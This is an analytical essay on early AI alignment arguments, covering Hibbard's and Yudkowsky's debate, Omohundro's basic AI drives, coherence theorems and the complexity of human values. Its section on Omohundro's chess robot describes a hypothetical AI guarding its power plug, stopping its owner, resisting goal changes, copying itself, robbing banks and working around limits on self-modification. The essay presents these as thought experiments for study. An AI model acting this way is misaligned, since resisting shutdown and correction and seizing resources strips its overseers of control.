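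Yudkowsky's example of technical failure was a neural network, a program that learns from examples, which the US Army supposedly trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It did well on the researchers' photographs but was useless afterward. All the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky admitted in a footnote that he had found no first-hand report of the story, though failures of this kind are a real concern for people who build such networks.

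He then applied the lesson to a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, for making superintelligent machines love people. Engineers would train simple machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded a machine and unhappiness punished it. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine, given enough power, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

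The two men had been arguing since 2003, when Hibbard, in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, accused Yudkowsky's institute of ignoring the role of politics in making AI safe. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) charged Yudkowsky with contradicting himself, because the AI in Yudkowsky's story was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. Hibbard also objected that he had already replaced his 2001 proposal. In a 2004 paper, he had suggested that machines keep learning what human happiness is and be rewarded by people's agreement when they get it right.

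Yudkowsky replied that "the AI *is* the code", so there is no separate AI to review the program and reject anything that looks wrong. He argued that a young AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so its trainers never get the chance to teach it that they don't count. Once it can make them, the vast number of tiny smiles outweighs the trainers' frowns.

A few days later Yudkowsky made the point more carefully, by separating the ability to tell two things apart from the decision to class them together. Suppose that trainers label three human smiles as good and a dozen pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car as bad. At least two rules fit these examples perfectly:

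| Item | In the training examples? | Rule 1: smiling people | Rule 2: anything shaped like a smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human smiles | Yes | Good | Good |
| Dogs, cats, boats | Yes | Bad | Bad |
| Galaxies, nanofactories | No | Bad | Bad |
| Molecular smiley faces | No | Bad | Good |

An AI that has learned the second rule can tell a person from a smiley face as well as anyone, but it classes both as good, and by its own standard this isn't a mistake. To teach the first rule, the trainers have to supply information that the new pictures don't contain, and making the AI more intelligent won't provide it.

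Hibbard answered that people agree almost unanimously on what counts as a human, so a sufficiently intelligent AI rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify as they do. Yudkowsky had already tried to block this reply by imagining molecular loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!", which would only imitate agreement, as smiley faces only imitate happiness. Hibbard also compared his AI to a baby, who begins with simple values about warmth and milk and develops a rich love for a particular mother. He thought a truly intelligent machine would elaborate its simple values in the same way.

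Yudkowsky's argument about contradiction is stronger than Hibbard's. Hibbard shows that a superintelligence would know what people mean by "human" and "happy", but a machine can know this and still have values that respond to something else. Yudkowsky doesn't show that training would produce the second rule. His example proves that the data are consistent with both rules, but a learning method might reliably favor the one that people intend. Hibbard asked him for a general demonstration that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, must lead to unfriendly AI, but Yudkowsky explained only how it could. Hibbard did not change his mind, and in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* he later called such worries "overly pessimistic about machines learning human values".

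Hibbard and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their tone suggests. Hibbard noted that reinforcement learning separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, and that Yudkowsky made the same separation. Neither proposed that programmers write out human values by hand. They disagreed about whether examples and rewards could give a machine the goal people intend.

### How close was this to the claim about simple goals?

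By 2006, Yudkowsky no longer believed that making an AI friendly would take little extra work. He told Hibbard that he couldn't think of any positive proposal in his own 2001 book that he still considered correct, apart from one piece of standard mathematics. He now held that AI in general is easier to build than AI that is safe for humans, which is part of what Bostrom's remark about simple goals seems to require.

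He put the reason most clearly two years later, in the comments on a post about his own mistakes. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, had written that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI. Yudkowsky (2008) answered in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that friendliness is the problem of building AI "in which large sections of the solution space have been crossed out", not a module that a team adds to an AI. Legg replied that Yudkowsky was therefore attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods.

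If Friendly AIs are a small part of all the AIs that people could build, then a team that will accept any AI has an easier job than a team that insists on a Friendly one. But AIs that care only about the digits of pi are also a small part, so a team that insisted on a pi calculator would have to reject most designs too, including every design with a goal that its builders can't predict. The argument therefore shows that it is harder to build an AI with a specific goal than to build one with any goal at all, but not that some specific goals are harder to achieve than others.

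Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard contains the beginning of an argument that an AI with a simple goal is easier to build. If builders must supply information to make an AI classify things as they do, then a goal that takes less information should leave them fewer ways to go wrong. A rule for computing the digits of pi, for example, fits on one line. Yudkowsky did not compare such a goal with human values in 2006. To do so, he would have had to say how much information human values contain, and whether an AI could get most of it by studying people.

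## What did Omohundro show about machines with simple goals?

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who ran the company Self-Aware Systems, came to the subject through economics. Yudkowsky and Hibbard had argued about whether training could give a machine the goal its builders intended. Omohundro asked what a powerful machine would do if it had the intended goal and that goal was as innocent as playing chess.

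*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. Omohundro described several "drives", or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and expected them in sufficiently advanced AI of any design. Bostrom developed the same idea in his thesis of instrumental convergence, but he thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He pointed out that most people have good reasons to fill out their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

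### The chess robot

Omohundro's main example is a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot can predict how events in the world will affect its future games, while an ordinary chess program searches only through moves on a board. It picks whatever action leads to the most wins.

Suppose the robot expects to win 10,000 more games if it keeps running, and there is a 10% chance that its owner will unplug it tonight. If it does nothing, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000. If it gives up 10 games to spend an hour guarding the plug, its expected utility is 9,990. So it guards the plug, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) extends this argument to a robot that believes the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it. That robot has a reason to stop the roboticist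 permanently, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

The robot would also resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers too, since it would then play less chess. It would have reason to copy itself, because copies would protect it against the loss of any one machine and could win more games, if its utility function counts their wins. It could play better with more computing power and use money to buy chess books and tutors, so it has reasons to break into computers and rob banks. It would also seek better search algorithms, since it could discover them once and use them for the rest of its existence.

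None of these steps depends on chess in particular. They do require a goal that the robot can always serve better with more time and resources, and a robot that can act away from the board. Omohundro also allowed for a few "perverse" exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to turn itself off.

In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish two forms of Omohundro's thesis. The weak form is that a typical AI could develop these drives, and the strong form is that it very likely would. They consider the weak form nearly certain, since every step toward the drives makes the AI better at achieving its goal. The strong form needs further assumptions, such as that the AI would sacrifice everything else to its goal, which is more plausible if its utility function is simple. They find it fairly reasonable to expect simple functions, because human morality is probably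 very complicated to encode and most of the goals people propose for AI are not. Their defense of the strong form therefore relies on a premise that is also needed for the claim that an AI with a simple goal is easier to build, so Omohundro's argument about drives can't independently support that premise.

### From a buried goal to a utility function

The chess robot starts out with a utility function, but Omohundro did not assume that every AI would. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), given in March 2008, he said his argument applied whether people built an AI from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. The AI's goal might at first be "buried, encoded in an algorithm". For instance, a program might play chess well by following thousands of rules of thumb, with no line of code that defines a good result.

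Omohundro argued that such an AI would dig out its goal and write it down as a utility function. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. An AI that can change its own software has a strong reason to improve it, because a better algorithm helps with everything it does afterward.
2. A careless change could alter its goal. An agent that loves books might become one that burns them, which is about the worst outcome by its present standard.
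3. Future versions of the AI will change themselves too. They can serve the present goal reliably only if the AI makes clear what that goal is.
4. Goals conflict. An AI that values both chess and checkers has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other, and a utility function settles this.
5. An AI whose choices fit no utility function can lose resources and get nothing in return, so it gains by making its choices consistent.

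Omohundro didn't think builders could easily stop an AI from changing itself. If they denied it access to its own machine code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they gave it a kind of revulsion at changing itself, it might build a separate agent to run the changed program.

Once an AI has an explicit utility function, it has reason to protect that function, but Omohundro listed three exceptions. A strange utility function might reward the AI for changing the function itself. If the function is very large, the AI might delete parts it never expects to use. The AI might also add a term that makes it value revenge, then show this term to its rivals to deter attacks.

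If the argument works, advanced AI ends up with a utility function, as in the classical picture, even if its programmers never wrote one. But the argument gives no reason to expect a short utility function. If the builders' code contains complicated preferences, a faithful translation would be complicated too. The AI would do this translation itself, so a long result would add nothing to the work builders do at the start, which is what the ease claim is about.

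Omohundro later gave a more ordinary reason to expect utility functions, which is that designers will want them. His example in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013) is Iron Dome, Israel's missile defense system. The goal "Prevent incoming missiles from causing harm" is inadequate because each interception takes two missiles that cost $50,000 each, and many incoming rockets are cheap, inaccurate and likely to land in a field. Suppose interception always works, and a rocket has a 1% chance of doing $2 million in damage. The expected damage is $20,000, so the rocket isn't worth intercepting for $100,000. If the chance is 10%, the expected damage is $200,000, and the rocket is worth intercepting. Even for a machine with one narrow job, designers who want it to make such trade-offs consistently have to decide what counts as harm and how much preventing each kind is worth.

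### How can a preference cost money?

The last step in the argument for explicit goals depends on the expected utility theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 and other economists later extended. In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), Omohundro summarized the theorem as showing that an agent is "vulnerable to resource loss with no benefit" unless it behaves as if it maximizes expected utility, for some utility function and some set of probabilities.

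His example in Memphis was an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose that it starts in Chicago with $100 and will pay $10 to move to a city it prefers. It pays $10 to go to New York, $10 more to go to Memphis, and another $10 to go back to Chicago. It is now where it started, with $70. After two more rounds it has $10 left. No utility function can describe these preferences, because the numbers would have to satisfy

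U(Memphis) > U(New York) > U(Chicago) > U(Memphis)

and no number is greater than itself.

Omohundro thought that markets and natural selection gradually remove weaknesses like this one, but only where a competitor is already exploiting them. A self-improving AI could examine its own design for every weakness that anyone might exploit. He expected it to remove all of them, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

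Omohundro's summary combines two things that later writers separate. The theorem itself doesn't mention losing money. It starts from four axioms about an agent's preferences, which Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C |
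| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, the agent will give up B for a gamble on A and C when the chance of A is high enough, but not when it is too low |
| Independence | If the agent prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead |

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four behaves as if it maximizes expected utility. The three-cities story is a separate argument, called a money pump, that a sensible agent would satisfy one of them, transitivity.

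Money pumps support some of the four axioms better than others. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, finds compelling ones for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity. Bales explains why with an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk of a terrible outcome, however tiny. This agent violates continuity and may look foolish, but it does get a little safety for its penny. Thornley objects in *There are no coherence theorems* that even the better money pumps are not theorems, because they rely on further assumptions that may well be false. He thinks one assumption behind the completeness argument is probably false. Bales suspects that the completeness argument does succeed when it is used to predict an AI's behavior.

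### Would an AI bother to become consistent?

Even if an inconsistency could cost an AI money, removing it might cost more. Bostrom made this point in 2012, in the same paper as his remark about simple goals, when discussing Dutch books, which are sets of bets that exploit inconsistent beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and also a 60% chance of no rain. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. It will then have paid $1.20 for tickets that bring in exactly $1.

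Bostrom concluded that such cases give an agent no "strong general instrumental reasons" to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookie, or that refuses to bet, loses little by leaving them alone and saves effort. Bostrom was writing about probabilities and Omohundro's three cities are about preferences, but the same reasoning applies, since the traveler loses nothing if nobody sells it tickets. Omohundro's condition about expense already allows for this reply, so he and Bostrom differ mainly over how often consistency is worth the effort.

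Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh add that people are inconsistent but seldom lose money repeatedly to the same trick. People buy extended warranties, for example, but don't keep buying them until they are broke. An AI that was equally hard to exploit would have only a weak incentive to become fully consistent. It might also see a danger in doing so, because an agent that maximizes expected utility will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out. An AI that doesn't fully understand its own values could write them down badly and lose some of them for good.

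Bales describes another problem, which the three cities can illustrate. To break the circle, the AI has to give up one of its preferences. Suppose it designs a successor that ranks Memphis first, New York second and Chicago third. The successor will pay to move from Chicago to Memphis. But the present AI prefers Chicago to Memphis, so by its own standard it has built a machine that spends money to make things worse. The theorem doesn't determine which preference to drop. An AI with inconsistent preferences therefore can't just find its utility function in its code, because there isn't a unique one.

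Exact consistency also takes a great deal of computation. Omohundro wrote that the number of steps in a straightforward calculation is proportional to N × S^N × A^N, where N is the number of time steps, S the number of possible sensations and A the number of possible actions. With ten of each, this comes to 10^21 steps, which would take a computer that does a billion steps per second more than 30,000 years. He concluded that real systems would only approximate the ideal, but that sufficiently powerful ones would still have all the drives. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists the assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback of the classical account of agents.

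Another objection is that the theorem describes only behavior. An agent can act as if it maximizes a utility function without containing one. Bales points out that any behavior fits some utility function. Someone who pays to travel from Chicago to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago may be going in pointless circles, or may be a tourist who wants to be in New York on Monday, in Memphis on Tuesday and home on Wednesday. We can't predict what an AI will do without knowing what sort of utility function it is likely to have, and the theorem doesn't provide this.

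The theorem therefore does not show that an AI will write its goal down. For that, Omohundro has to rely on his other reason, that future versions of the AI will need a clear record of what it wants. This is plausible for an AI that redesigns itself by reasoning about its own code. Bales doubts whether we should expect AI to modify itself this way, and thinks that people, competition and the use of AI to develop other AI are more likely sources of pressure toward consistency. He accepts the weaker conclusion that such pressures will move advanced AI some way toward maximizing expected utility, especially in situations it often encounters or where others are likely to exploit it.

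These objections weaken the chess robot argument less than they weaken the argument about explicit goals. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro restates the case for self-protection without mentioning utility. A machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off. A robot with somewhat inconsistent preferences could follow this reasoning. But the claim that an AI with a simple goal is easier to build depends more on the weaker argument about explicit goals, since it requires a machine with a separate place for its goal.

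### Harmful systems as the easier ones to design

In 2008, Omohundro argued that a harmless-sounding goal can lead to harm. He warned that people would have to design even a chess robot very carefully, which implies that safety takes extra work, but he wasn't comparing the difficulty of different designs. He made that comparison in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, which he posted as a preprint in February 2013 and published in a journal in 2014. It can't have been the source of Bostrom's remark about simple goals, which came out in 2012.

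In *Some simple systems would be very harmful* (2013), an excerpt from the preprint, Omohundro argues that harmful systems are easier to design than safe ones and more powerful, contrary to what people might expect. He writes that most simple utility functions will cause harmful behavior, and that it is easy to design simple ones that would be extremely harmful. The journal's publisher quoted this passage in its press release, *Preventing AI from developing anti-social and potentially harmful behaviour* (2014). The article became the journal's most downloaded, according to *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest* (Omohundro, 2014).

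He lists seven kinds of harmful system, from bad to worse:

| Kind | Description |
|---|---|
| Sloppy | Its designers meant it to be safe but made mistakes |
| Simplistic | Its designers meant no harm, but its goal has harmful consequences they didn't intend |
| Greedy | Its utility function rewards controlling as much matter and free energy as possible |
| Destructive | Its utility function rewards using up free energy as fast as possible |
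| Murderous | Its utility function rewards destroying other systems |
| Sadistic | Its utility function rewards thwarting other systems' goals and lowering their utility |
| Sadoprolific | Its utility function rewards creating as many other systems as possible and thwarting their goals |

The chess robot is one of the simplistic systems, and a superintelligence that calculates pi would be another. Omohundro adds that once designs for powerful autonomous systems are widely available, turning one into a harmful system would take only "simple modifications to the utility function". For example, someone could make a finished chess robot destructive by changing its utility function from the number of games won to the amount of free energy used.

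This is much closer to the ease claim than anything in the 2008 argument, but Omohundro compares harmful systems with safe ones, while Bostrom compares simple goals with human values. Harmful systems also include every failed attempt at a safe one, so Omohundro's comparison doesn't show that any particular harmful goal is easy to build. Yudkowsky's comparison between Friendly AI and all other AI has the same limit.

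The seven kinds also differ in how simple they are. Free energy is a physical quantity with an exact definition, so a destructive system's goal may be fairly short. A sadistic system has to work out what other systems want before it can thwart them. If U₁, U₂ and so on are the other systems' utilities, one could write its goal as

U = −(U₁ + U₂ + …)

Without the minus sign, the same formula describes a machine whose goal is for every other system to achieve its own goals. Such a machine might not be safe, since the other systems could have terrible goals. But its utility function is no longer than the sadistic machine's, and programmers would find it just as hard to measure what others want. So if a sadistic goal is easy to write, a benevolent-sounding one is about as easy, and making it safe is the extra work.

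The point about small changes applies only once someone has finished a classical design. The goal is then almost all that remains to be written, so how long the project takes could depend on whether that goal is easy or hard.

Omohundro also worried that harmful systems would have a competitive advantage over safe ones. A safe system has to respect limits that a harmful one can ignore, so he expected it to need more resources just to keep up. He proposed preventing harmful systems from being created where possible and stopping the rest early. He compared them to forest fires, which are relatively easy to put out at first but extremely hard to contain once they have spread.

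In 2016, Omohundro was still warning about chess robots, but he did not think the problem was hopeless. He wrote that people need to create goals "aligned with human values" as well as intelligence, and asked whether this was impossibly difficult. "I've seen no evidence that it's extremely hard," he answered, but in the same sentence he cautioned that simple proposals tend to create complex incentives, which lead to the same bad behavior in a more complicated form. This is consistent with what he wrote in 2013, because a safe goal can be much harder to design than a harmful one and still be achievable. For example, a safe goal might take a good team five years to design, and a harmful one an afternoon.

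## Why were human values thought to need a long description?

Between 2007 and 2011, Yudkowsky argued for complexity of value, the thesis that any short description of human values leaves out something that matters. He made the argument first in essays for the blog Overcoming Bias and then in a conference paper.

### What counts as a short description?

The usual measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The first million digits of pi look patternless, but a program of a few hundred characters can print them. A million coin flips, written as ones and zeros, take up 125,000 bytes, and almost certainly no program much shorter than that can print them.

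This is because there are fewer short programs than sequences. A million coin flips have 2^1,000,000 possible sequences. There are fewer than 2^999,990 programs shorter than 999,990 bits, and each prints at most one sequence. So fewer than one sequence in 2^10, or 1,024, can be printed by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the sequence itself.

No general method can calculate an object's Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a short program that produces an object shows that the object is simple, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is complex. Yudkowsky's thesis that human values have no short description is therefore hard to prove.

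Arbital's *Complexity of value*, from an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to write, uses the counting argument to get around this difficulty. It argues that if an exact description of value took 1,000 bytes, we should expect every attempt to reduce it to a simple principle to fail, because fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of that length can be compressed even to 990 bytes. (That figure is for a saving of 10 bits. For 10 bytes, it is about one in a trillion trillion.) But the argument applies to strings picked at random, and human values were not picked at random. A million digits of pi would also look incompressible to someone who didn't know where they came from. The case for complexity therefore needs evidence about human values themselves.

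### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that can reset time. Its user sets the probability of a reset for each outcome, and an outcome's final chance is proportional to its ordinary chance times the chance of no reset. With a fair coin, a 99% chance of a reset after heads and a 1% chance after tails, the odds become

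heads : tails = 0.5 × 0.01 : 0.5 × 0.99 = 1 : 99

The user in the story is in a wheelchair outside a burning building where their elderly mother is trapped. The pump doesn't accept English, so the user holds up a photo, has the pump's scanners match it to the mother's body, and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her into the air. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it makes any future in which the user presses it extremely unlikely. A burning beam kills the user before they can press it.

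If the user had forbidden explosions, the mother might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. The user had asked only for distance, but wanted her alive, healthy and not traumatized. The user would also rather not lose the family dog, but would accept that to save her. Would saving her be worth losing every copy of a Bach fugue? What if only her head could be saved, and a team stood ready to freeze it? Each answer depends on a value that the previous answers don't settle. A human rescuer never thinks of blowing up the building, so people don't notice the values that rule this out. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He accepted that this morality has a finite length, because a brain is finite, but saw no reason to think it was small.

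The disaster depends on how strongly the pump favors the outcomes it is set to prefer. Suppose a firefighter has a 1 in 10 chance of carrying the mother out, and the gas main has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of exploding. The explosion becomes likelier than the rescue only if the user's settings favor it over the rescue by a factor of more than 100,000. With weaker settings, the crude wish would probably work. Yudkowsky allowed for this by treating genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent as a separate case. His conclusion is about machines that search widely and push hard toward a goal, as a superintelligence might.

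### Can one principle replace the rest?

People often told Yudkowsky that they had found the one simple utility function that a superintelligence needs. In *Fake Utility Functions* (December 2007) he replied that a human brain contains "a thousand shards of desire". A mother's love for her daughter, for example, isn't derived from some other value. He described people who want an AI to maximize complexity and expect it to encourage motherly love because family relationships are complex. An AI with this goal would look for the most complex thing it could make, whether or not that involved families. Besides, someone who recommends complexity because it leads to love evidently values love itself.

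The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, among them life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Some of these look like means to others. A little more freedom often makes a person a little happier, so someone who can make only small changes might promote freedom for the sake of happiness. But as Arbital points out, a powerful AI that cared only about happiness would have more effective ways to produce it, such as creating a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness with no freedom.

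Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, put several moral theories through a test of this kind. They imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years, ask for a consistent set of moral principles and enforce them throughout the universe forever. Like the golem in some Jewish folktales, it does exactly what people tell it to do. They then ask what a superintelligence would do with each theory as its goal:

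| Final goal | What a superintelligence might do |
|---|---|
| Maximize pleasure in human brains | Alter brains so that lying still on the ground feels as good as possible |
| Maximize reward signals in any kind of mind | Build trillions of tiny minds, each with its reward at the highest number it can reach |
| Minimize human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy human desires | Rewire people to want only to lie on the ground |
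| Obey a rule against harming humans | Follow the programmers' definition of "harm"; if that is pain, tamper with brains |

Most people would hate all of these outcomes, which suggests that people value more than any of the theories includes. Somebody who believes that pleasure is the only good might accept the first. Muehlhauser and Helm admit they can't show that every theory fails, and they name more than a dozen that they don't try, including Kantian ethics and virtue theories. The goals they try are a handful of an enormous number of short programs.

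They also cite psychological evidence from an experiment in which researchers showed men photos of two women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes secretly handed over the other photo. Few men noticed the switch. Those who didn't readily explained the choice they hadn't made, for example by praising the woman's smile when the woman they had picked looked solemn. The experiment suggests that people are bad at reporting what they want, which would make their values hard to write down. But this doesn't show that a description of those values must be long, since even something short, like a stranger's PIN, can be hard to discover.

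A more formal argument has the same problem. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* draws on proofs by ethicists that seem to rule out any formal definition of a good outcome that respects all our strong moral intuitions. If no utility function can respect them all, a longer one can't either. The theorems are evidence that human values are hard to formalize, but they don't show that those values need a long description.

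### Does it help to teach by example?

Programmers might avoid writing a long description by training a machine on examples, as Hibbard had proposed. Yudkowsky argued in *Magical Categories* (2008) that the complexity of values causes problems for this approach too.

There are 2^4 = 16 possible black-and-white pictures that are two pixels wide and two pixels high. A concept such as "smile" either includes or excludes each picture, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible concepts. Each labeled picture halves the number of concepts that still fit. After 10 labels, 2^6 = 64 concepts remain, and the learner's built-in biases determine which one it picks. Yudkowsky's example used pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2^65,536 of those, and the number of concepts is 2 raised to that number.

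This is equally true of "tank" and "cat", and machines do learn to recognize cats. Yudkowsky thought that concepts like "good" were harder because people draw their boundaries using many values at once, and new situations involve values that earlier ones didn't. He gave the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose husband and parents fought in court over whether to keep her alive. An AI could study every living and dead person in ancient Greece without learning whether turning off her life support would be murder, because no ancient Greek was on life support. A pi calculator doesn't face this difficulty, because its rule already determines every digit.

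Arbital contrasts values with factual knowledge. Natural selection shaped human brains to find fruit and avoid snakes, and people later used the same brains to work out general relativity. Learning about the world apparently has a simple core, and a mind that has it can answer questions unlike any it has met before. If values have no such core, an AI that gets a hundred moral questions right may still get the next one wrong. The evidence that values lack a core has to come from examples like Schiavo's, not from counting pictures, and those examples will not convince someone who thinks a single principle settles her case.

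### Why might a near miss be worthless?

A long description would matter less if a rough version were almost as good. An AI with 95% of human values might then produce 95% of what people hope for. In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky argued that losing one part could instead lose nearly everything, and imagined minds that have almost all human values but lack one:

- A mind that never gets bored replays its single best experience until the end of time.
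- A mind that doesn't care whether its feelings are about anything real enjoys the sense of having made a discovery or helped a friend, and does neither.
- A mind that doesn't value experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this was possible.)

LessWrong's *complexity of value* compares specifying most, but not all, of human values to dialing nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% like your friend.

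The phone number is only an analogy, but *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015) describes a mechanism by which an incomplete goal can fail. Suppose an AI maximizes the number of human-shaped objects that look happy. In everyday life, nearly all such objects are people, so the number is a fair guide to human happiness. But the goal doesn't specify the objects' size or moral worth. A metric ton of material is enough for about 14 people of 70 kilograms, or for a million smiling figures of one gram each. The AI makes the figures, because it will take anything its goal leaves out to whatever extreme raises the count. Hibbard's 2001 proposal has this flaw, which he had acknowledged by 2012, according to Soares.

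Yudkowsky claimed that more than one possible omission would be fatal, but not that all of them would be. The mechanism also depends on the AI being able to pursue its goal without serious opposition. A commenter in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a page of responses to the essay, argued that nobody could optimize a single function so relentlessly without an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. Another objected that Yudkowsky's broader claim, that a future without human values would very probably be dull, has no definite meaning until somebody says how to sample from all the possible goals. The economist Robin Hanson, who had read all of Yudkowsky's posts, still disagreed with the conclusion and asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that people use the values evolution gave them when they judge its path to be fortunate.

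Yudkowsky brought the argument together in *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011), which Bostrom cited a year later. Some AI researchers thought it narrow-minded to bind future minds to human values. He replied that the wish to let other minds develop in their own way is itself a human value, and that an AI with a random utility function would probably not share it. In the abstract of the shorter conference version, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), he called the problem solvable, "but not simply or trivially so". He recommended that an AI learn human values in detail, so he did not conclude that programmers would have to write them out themselves.

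### How long could the description be?

Nobody has measured the length of human values. The human genome does set an upper limit on the part that people inherit through their DNA. It has about 3.1 billion letters, and each is one of four, which takes two bits to record:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 million bytes

The human genome holds slightly more data than a compact disc. Whatever in our DNA disposes us to love our children or dislike monotony has to fit in that space along with the instructions for building organs such as the liver, so innate values probably take up a small fraction of it.

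The limit leaves out everything people learn from their families, languages and cultures. It also leaves out the setting in which a genome works. DNA produces a person only inside a living cell, in a womb, in a world with the right chemistry, so the genome's 775 million bytes are not a complete program for producing one.

A bigger difficulty is that the genome gives a maximum, while the thesis needs a minimum. If innate values took up a thousandth of the genome, they would still be thousands of times as long as a program for pi. But nothing in the calculation prevents them from being much shorter than that. (How well length predicts the work of building an AI is a separate question.)

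A long list of values could also have a short source. A commenter in *What is human morals and metamorals?* pointed to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose function for judging positions had 8,000 parts. If its makers lost all of them, they could still build a strong player, because they know the aim is to win at chess. The commenter thought human values were likewise implementation details and not the real target. Someone replied that if Deep Blue loved the 8,000 parts for their own sake, those parts would be its real target. This seems right about people. Evolution favored whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, but parents who love their children don't see that love as a dispensable means of spreading genes.

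Arbital considers an even shorter source, a program that reruns evolution until it produces a species much like humanity. This might take a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, with only about 100 states. If such a program exists, human values could have a low Kolmogorov complexity, because the measure ignores how long a program takes to run. Arbital excludes the program because it would use an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. The thesis is therefore about descriptions that somebody could acceptably use, and Kolmogorov complexity is only a rough guide to those.

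### Pointing at values instead of listing them

An AI that can study people can use a much shorter description of their values, because the details are already in people's heads. The phrase "whatever these people would want on reflection" has 46 characters, but it may pick out something that would take millions of bytes to write in full. In mathematical notation, K(x) is the complexity of x, the length of the shortest program that produces it, and K(x | y) is that length when the program has y as an input. K(values) could be very large while K(values | people) is small.

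Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to extrapolate what humanity would want is a pointer of this kind, and his thesis is compatible with it. Arbital restricts the thesis to an AI that must be complete when it is built, with no further chance to look at humans. It summarizes the thesis as "no simple and non-meta solution", where a meta solution tells the AI how to find its goal instead of stating the goal. So a person can accept that human values are complex and still think a fairly short program could lead an AI to them.

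The standard reply is that programmers would have to make the pointer precise. Muehlhauser and Helm favor this approach but list many questions it leaves open, including whose values the AI should extrapolate, by what procedure, whether different people's values would converge, whether a computer could do the extrapolation at all, and whether it could do so without causing unacceptable harm. The 46 characters are enough for a human reader, who already knows what people are and what it means to want something, but a machine that lacked these concepts would need them first.

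Commenters on *Fake Utility Functions* disagreed about how much complexity human values would add to an AI. One thought an AI needed only the goal of interpreting instructions correctly, because it could ask about anything unclear, and language is simpler than language and morality together. Another answered that an AI can't tell what someone means by "get grandma out of the burning house" without a full model of the speaker's mind, and that such a model is a bigger thing to build than a grasp of morality.

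Reflection might also simplify the values themselves. Muehlhauser and Helm ask whether a person who could choose their own desires would keep the craving for ice cream, and suggest that our considered values may be simpler and easier to specify than our present ones. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010) argues that even complex values could lead to a simple future. If people decided after long thought that they wanted something simple, a short goal would have been right from the start, but they would not have known which one without that thought.

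The reply about precision is correct, but it doesn't show that a pointer would be nearly as long as a full list. The pointer's length depends on what the AI already knows. If the AI has learned what people are and what they want while learning about the world, its builders don't have to supply that information and only have to make the AI act on it.

### Understanding and caring

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, complaining that people were citing it as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He called that view obviously false and added that the Outcome Pump, the essay's imaginary device, isn't an AI. He said his point had always been that the complexity of human values matters because it bears on what people would have to get a superintelligence to want.

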